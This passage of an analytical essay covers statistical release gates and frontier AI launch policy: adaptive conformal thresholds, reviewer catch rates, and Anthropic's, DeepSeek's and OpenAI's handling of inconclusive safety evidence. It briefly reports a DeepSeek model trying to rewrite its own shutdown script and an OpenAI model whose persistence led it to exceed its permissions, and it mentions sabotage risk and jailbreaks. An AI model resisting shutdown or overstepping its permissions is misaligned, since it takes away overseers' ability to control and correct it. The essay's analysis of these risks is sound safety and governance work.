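The company could also adjust its threshold continuously. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, does this without assuming exchangeability. It replaces the fixed error limit α of a conformal method with a working limit α_t, which it updates after each outcome:

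α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the latest decision was an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. In a release gate, an error would be a false release, and the company would recalculate the release threshold from the working limit after each update. If the company caps false releases at 2.5% of all candidates, one false release lowers the working limit as much as 39 other outcomes raise it. The working limit therefore stops drifting only when one candidate in 40 is a false release.

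Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict a range for each day's stock volatility that would contain the actual value 90% of the time. They show results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a fixed limit clearly failed on them. One of the four is Fannie Mae, which they follow through the 2008 crisis. The adaptive method's success rate strayed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce.

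Its guarantee holds for any sequence of data, but only over a long run. With 400 candidates and the stock test's step size of 0.005, the average error rate could be 49 percentage points away from the 2.5% cap. A step size of 0.11 reduces that possible gap to 2.5 points, but then a single false release pushes the working limit below zero, and the gate releases nothing for the next 30 candidates, or almost four weeks.

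Stock outcomes also arrive the next day. If harm from a release takes three months to appear, 104 more candidates have reached the gate by then. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that their delayed version of the rule is equivalent to running a separate rule for each step of the delay, each updated only from its own outcomes. In the example, that means 104 rules with three or four updates each, and a bound about 104 times as wide. They also argue that a delay should be judged mainly against how long old errors stay informative. A three-month delay is a serious problem if a new base model arrives every four months.

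Delays can also cause overcorrection because a system makes several decisions before it sees the effect of an update, as *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out. If one faulty test lets through three unsafe candidates in a month, the rule later tightens three times, even though fixing the test would have been enough. A long review queue adds to the delay because, in the setting Saketos and colleagues study, the outcome of a deferred case arrives only after an expert finishes reviewing it.

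Random audits can fill in for missing outcomes. The method in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) divides each threshold adjustment by the probability of observing the outcome. With 5% audits, each observed outcome moves the threshold 20 times as far, which is correct on average but makes the threshold jump around. If the company never audits blocked candidates, that probability is zero and no weighting can correct for the missing outcomes. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) covers the extreme case, in which automatic decisions never get feedback and the system learns only from random queries. For 400 cases, its formula calls for queries on about 14%, or 54 cases, and the guarantee may fall short of its target by an amount of the same order.

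*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines reviews, audits and threshold updates in one rule. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-checks the others at a fixed rate. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, so more cases go to review, while an error found in a review lowers it slightly. If the target is to let at most 10% of errors escape and the spot-check rate is 5%, an error found in a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found in a review.

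Gibbs and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of answers to harmful requests, with 7,040 and 1,361 items, using repeated votes by GPT-5.4 as the confidence score. The share of unsafe answers that escaped was close to the target, though slightly above it on the smaller set for two of the three versions tested. However, the bound on the gap between the escape rate and the target depends on the number of errors. With 5% spot checks and the company's 32 unsafe candidates, the bound allows a gap of more than 60 percentage points. They also assume that the expert is always right. Continuous updating therefore suits a gate that judges thousands of outputs a day, but a company with 8 candidates a week should reset its thresholds on a schedule.

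### When the reviewers change

The thresholds also depend on the catch rate, which can change even if the candidates don't. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) train a system that uses the expert's recent results to help decide whether to defer. The system sees those results only for deferred cases. They compare it with a standard system that ignores time.

On everyday images, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators, and by 0.8 to 3.8 points when the annotators' actual answers were replayed, although the smallest of these latter gains could be chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for general patients and from 0.77 to 0.81 for emergency patients. This test exaggerated the changes in a simulated radiologist's accuracy to make the methods easier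 to tell apart. The gains on hate speech, with invented accuracy curves, were 0.9 to 1.4 points.

Most of the benefit came from learning when experts usually tire. On the images, removing all feedback about the expert's results lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback became more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern. A release team is more likely to face that problem, since its catch rate may change because an experienced reviewer leaves or because people come to trust the tests. These changes don't follow a daily pattern that can be learned, so the company has to keep measuring the catch rate.

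Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an expert's performance recovers. The same problem arises in the running example if the catch rate falls to 50%, just below the level that makes band 3 worth reviewing. The company should then block the band, but this leaves reviewers with no ordinary cases that could show whether they have improved. The company should therefore keep sending them seeded cases and a few real candidates from band 3.

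### Signs that something has gone wrong

Audits are slow, so the company should also watch figures that it gets for free.

| Signal | Possible harmless cause | Possible problem | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deferral rate rises | More submissions of a difficult kind | New models don't suit the tests, or teams are aiming for review | Rates by team and type of candidate |
| Scores bunch just inside the deferral band | Coarse scores, or teams fixing real defects until they pass | Teams are adjusting scores to avoid a block | Hidden tests, and what changed between submissions |
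| Reviewers almost always agree with the gate | The gate is right | Reviewers are copying it | Seeded cases, with the gate's estimate hidden |
| Incidents occur among automatic releases | The few false releases the company expected | The risk estimates are out of date, or the tests miss a defect | Whether the incidents share a cause |

Each signal needs a baseline. With 15% of candidates going to review, the company should expect about 16 deferrals in a quarter, and 24 would be unusual. It should expect about one false release a quarter, and four or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A single severe incident is reason enough to stop automatic releases of that kind. The easiest way to detect bunching is to count the scores just below and just above the block threshold. If 12 candidates are just below 19% and only two are just above, chance is an unlikely explanation. If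 scores were equally likely to fall on either side, 12 or more of the 14 would be below the threshold less than 1% of the time.

Agreement, a high approval rate and the absence of a signal each prove little by themselves. Deng notes that changes in the scores don't measure how risk has changed at a given score, so the scores could stay the same while candidates with those scores became more dangerous.

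### Who may change a threshold

In Deng's framework, the people responsible for risk set the error limits, the confidence level and the allowance for change, while operations staff supply the score bands, the audit rate and the limits on workload. A company could copy this by giving authority over release risk to one person who doesn't manage a team that submits candidates. Submitters and reviewers can propose changes but shouldn't approve them.

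The company should decide on any threshold change before it sees the next candidate's results. If the release threshold is 3.5% and an important launch comes in at 4%, someone will find a good argument for 4.5%. Even if the argument is correct, a threshold that moves whenever a candidate misses it can't block a release. The company should also choose the evidence for the change in advance. Deng requires the bank to choose which period's audits to use before anyone sees the errors. If the bank could choose the best of three periods afterwards, a 5% chance of wrongly approving automation could rise to as much as 15%.

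Frequent resets also respond to noise. Even if the risk in band 2 stays at 3%, there is a 35% chance that the next 100 candidates include four or more unsafe ones, which would put the measured risk above the 3.5% release threshold. A company that used only the latest year's record would move the band into review about one year in three, even though the risk hadn't changed. It should combine old and new records unless audits or incidents suggest that the risk has changed.

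Whoever is on duty should be able to tighten a threshold for everyone immediately, sending more candidates to review, because too much review does less harm than too little as long as the team can keep up. Loosening a threshold should wait for the scheduled reset.

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) recommends keeping thresholds outside the model, in a numbered version of the policy, and storing the version number with each decision. The company can then replay old candidates under a proposed threshold and see which decisions would change. If a reset moves some candidates from review to automatic release, the company should audit a larger share of them for the first few months, because it will otherwise learn least about the decisions it has just changed.

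## Deciding frontier model launches, where past cases are few

A laboratory that launches a frontier model has almost none of the past cases needed to calibrate a release gate. Ten launches without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per launch is below 26%. Getting that bound below 5% would take 59 such launches, or almost 15 years at four a year. Conformal methods don't solve the problem, because a laboratory that has never had a catastrophic launch has no past unsafe candidates to rank a new one against. Every candidate then gets a p-value of 1, and the gate can't release anything.

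A longer record wouldn't fix this, because each frontier model can do things its predecessors couldn't. The next launch therefore isn't exchangeable with past ones, and the worst failure may be one that no earlier model was capable of. The cost formulas still apply, but under them the gate would defer every launch to people. If a catastrophic release were 100,000 times as bad as a human review, the release threshold would be 0.001%, and no test could show that a new model's risk was that low. People already make these decisions, and they need a rule for when tests neither establish nor exclude a danger.

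### When models pass the tests that used to clear them

Anthropic has documented this problem in some detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023, originally committed the company to applying a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a stated capability. ASL-3 mainly addresses models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It includes classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

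In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the relevant models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026), explaining a later policy rewrite, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Such tests are informative mainly when models fail them, because a model that can't answer virology questions is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, while one that can may still be useless for the practical steps.

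Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Collecting more data is often the best way to resolve doubts about a routine update, but for a frontier model the data may come too late.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with AI research in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned the ability to automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic determined that it had not, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals. It published a sabotage risk report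 for the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

In both cases Anthropic did roughly what crossing the threshold would have required, without settling whether the model had crossed it.

### When safeguards can replace an answer

Whether that is a good policy depends mostly on what the safeguards cost and how well they work. A laboratory can release a model as it is, release it with extra safeguards or hold it back. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, and L the expected loss from releasing such a model unprotected. The safeguards cost S and prevent a share e of the loss, and holding the model back costs H. The expected costs are then:

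- release as it is: p × L
- release with safeguards: S + p × (1 − e) × L
- hold: H

Releasing with safeguards is better than releasing without them if p is above S/(e × L), and better than holding the model if p is below (H − S)/((1 − e) × L).

Suppose L is 100,000 units and H is 2,000 units. The table compares two sets of safeguards. One costs 100 units and prevents 90% of the loss, and the other costs 1,500 units and prevents 50%.

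| p | Release as it is | Cheap, strong safeguards | Costly, weak safeguards | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 110 | 1,550 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 600 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 15% | 15,000 | 1,600 | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 3,100 | 16,500 | 2,000 |

With the cheap safeguards, releasing the model with safeguards is the best choice for any p between 0.1% and 19%. Two experts who put the risk at 1% and 15% would therefore choose the same launch. With the costly safeguards, releasing with safeguards is never the best choice, and the best choice switches from releasing without them to holding the model when p reaches 2%. The same two experts would then choose opposite decisions, so the laboratory would have to resolve the ambiguity about p.

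Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. It could implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but it warns that the safeguards for more capable models may be impossible without help from others. It cites a RAND report in which the highest standard for securing model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". The precautionary default worked in 2025 because good safeguards happened to be affordable, so its success then is weak evidence that it will work at the next threshold.

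The laboratory also has to estimate e, which may be as uncertain as p. Attackers keep looking for jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee that its protections will hold against them.

### What current policies do with inconclusive evidence

Anthropic's earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Since October 2024, the policy had also required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If it couldn't make that case, it had to add safeguards or wait.

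Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that burden of proof only in its recommendations for the whole industry, under which developers should make a "strong argument" that, for example, their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It plans instead to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections and publish Risk Reports, which set out the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. If the evidence is inconclusive, the policy therefore sets no fixed response beyond keeping the existing protections.

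The policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Uncertainty about competitors can therefore remove an obligation to wait, although Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

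#### DeepSeek's safety margin

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, faces a harder version of the problem because it publishes its models' weights. A company can put classifiers around a model on its own servers, but the published weights don't include them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. By that measure, the guardrails prevented 70% of the attempts, and anyone who downloaded the model would lose that protection.

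On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which 程 (2026) describes in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with a reference set of frontier models, then places it in one of three tiers.

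| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis must show a documented safety margin |

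DeepSeek takes its red lines, which mark unacceptable levels of risk, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L3, it keeps the weights private if the evidence is inconclusive. This default is clearer than Anthropic's, but DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer the same model through its website. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can also pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

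The margin is the policy's weak point. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full margin analyses, and 程 calls quantifying the margin one of the policy's real tests. The policy's status is also in some doubt, because the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which worked from copies that users had saved.

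Anthropic's first policy required a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer meant to leave room for a model to improve with further scaling before it reached a threshold. The company dropped the requirement in October 2024 because nobody could predict capabilities well enough to say how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that its latest tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Leaving the margin to an expert's judgment avoids the need to set a number, but outsiders cannot check that judgment.

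#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that every policy in its original 2024 survey used capability thresholds. By December 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in its second version and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was in its third.

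Outsiders may not be able to tell from such policies what a company will do with doubtful evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve policies and found their commitments too vague for readers to predict company decisions or determine whether companies had kept the commitments. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the weakness.

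In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence is hard for a gate to judge because it can both raise an agent's score on ordinary tasks and lead the agent to exceed its permissions.

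The decision was the opposite of the one on the GPT-4o update in April 2025, when good metrics outweighed the doubts of expert testers. One case can't establish that OpenAI now holds a model back whenever its experts object. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of strong pressure on the industry to slow down. Readers also can't tell from Jain's phrase where the bar was or how far the model fell short.

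Laboratories have also started to wait at the training stage. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for better safeguards. The table above understates the value of such a delay, because the laboratory can use the time to lower S or raise e.

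### Arguments about precaution

The best argument for a precautionary default is that some releases are irreversible. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* makes this case for open-weight models. It considers DeepSeek's V3.2 unlikely to be dangerous, but argues that developers need to discover a dangerous capability before publishing the weights, because published weights can't be recalled. It cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was already public when people found it could produce child sexual abuse material. In the cost formulas, irreversibility raises L, which lowers the probability at which waiting becomes worthwhile.

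Precaution has drawbacks. If tests can no longer rule out a danger in any capable model, a policy of adding safeguards when in doubt means adding them to every capable model, and the test results stop affecting the decision. Safeguards adopted because of doubt also do little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and other companies, but found that its internal uncertainty weakened its public case. Withholding open weights also disadvantages defenders. DeepSeek argues that local copies let security teams protect their own systems and reduce everyone's dependence on a single provider.

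The most contentious objection is that waiting achieves little if other developers don't wait. Anthropic gives this as the main reason for its rewrite. If careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

In the invented example, suppose that a competitor's model would cause 80% of the harm anyway. The loss a laboratory can prevent by waiting then falls from 100,000 units to 20,000, and without safeguards, the risk at which it should hold the model rises from 2% to 10%. The arithmetic is correct, but every laboratory can apply it to its competitors. Each may then cite the others to justify releasing a model it would have held if it were the only developer.

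This argument makes approval harder at Anthropic and easier at DeepSeek. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and the company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. DeepSeek requires only the standard evaluation for a model weaker than the strongest open model. That seems reasonable for a single release, but the L1 limit rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger model, even a developer with no safety policy.

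### Risk reports in place of fixed thresholds

Anthropic's difficulties with its AI research threshold show why it wanted to rely less on fixed lines. The company wrote in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which are quite different, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. (If AI normally improved ninefold a year by some measure, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.) In July it revised the definition again to exclude cases where progress stays steady but would have slowed without help from AI.

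A threshold that needs this much interpretation isn't enough to decide a launch. Lists of required safeguards have a similar weakness, because a company has to write them years before it knows what the models will be like. A Risk Report can include whatever evidence turns out to matter, and unlike a pass or fail result, it shows its reasoning, so readers can see where they disagree.

The reports do not specify in advance any result that would stop a launch. Anthropic's chief executive approves both the assessment and the deployment that depends on it. The reports appear every three to six months rather than with each model, although Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

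The timing of the rewrite also looks suspicious. Two weeks after Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out entry-level automation of AI research, it adopted a policy with a much higher threshold for AI research. The change was less convenient for Anthropic than it looks, because the new policy covers sabotage by AI systems separately, and assessing that risk doesn't depend on a model crossing the research threshold. But version 3.4 itself suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, and doing so would answer much of the criticism.

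The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares company policies with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's signatories must establish "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and explain how these guide their decisions. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy.

The two approaches are compatible. Anthropic's thresholds failed because the available tests couldn't show whether a model was above or below them. That problem calls for a rule about doubtful results, which a Risk Report could include. For example, the laboratory could state before testing that it will hold the model if two of five named experts put the risk above 2%, or if a particular safeguard fails to stop more than a set number of attacks. The result may still be subjective, but nobody can change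 the criteria after seeing it.

### Tools that still work

Even when the probabilities are rough, it helps if the people responsible for a launch write down L, H, S and e before the results arrive. They can then see whether the experts' estimates of p fall on both sides of a limit, and so whether the disagreement is worth spending their remaining time on.

Margins should allow for sampling error as well as future improvements. Suppose a candidate completes 60% of 200 hacking tasks and the frontier reference model completes 65%. The candidate looks weaker than the frontier under DeepSeek's tiers, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 points worse to 4 points better, so it may belong in L3. A cautious rule would put it there unless the whole interval was below zero, which would take about 720 tasks per model at the same scores. This resembles AGO's rule that missing evidence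 does not count as a pass.

A laboratory can also use seeded models to measure its reviewers' catch rate without waiting for real launches. Anthropic plans to run adversarial exercises to test its auditing methods. It also aims for its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Comparing the two groups' findings gives a rough catch rate. If outsiders report 20 jailbreaks and the internal team had already found 14 of them, the rate is 70%, though this does not account for jailbreaks that both groups missed.

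Whether a model should launch can depend on the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose experts put the probability of a dangerous flaw at 10%, and the reviewers then find nothing. If they catch 90% of such flaws and raise no false alarms, the probability falls to 1.1%. If they catch half, it falls only to 5.3%. When good safeguards aren't available and the laboratory should hold the model if the probability is above 2%, a clean result justifies a release only in the first case. Testing the reviewers on ten seeded models would give only a rough estimate of their catch rate, but the laboratory would still learn far more than it could from a year's handful of real launches.

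Some parts of a launch do produce enough cases for the statistical methods. The classifiers around a model classify a great many conversations, so a laboratory can calibrate their thresholds, draw risk–coverage curves and audit random samples. It can therefore estimate e much better than p.

#### Outside review

Outside reviewers are useful mainly because they have different incentives and may notice different things. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, have close personal relationships with its staff, or depend on its goodwill for their income. Reviewers receive the Risk Report with almost no redactions and may publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. DeepSeek's ethics committee is internal, with at least seven members from teams including safety, legal, product and operations, and it brings in outside experts when necessary.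 ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires its safety evaluation teams to be independent of its release management teams. This should help, but the committee still includes people with an interest in the launch.

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a separate review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review doesn't consider whether the decisions were right, so a laboratory could pass it every year while approving every model.

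The full review may finish too late to inform the launch decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company wants this review to come before the board's own, and may later require that. If the comments arrive after a launch, the company can still withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall open weights, so those have to be reviewed before release.
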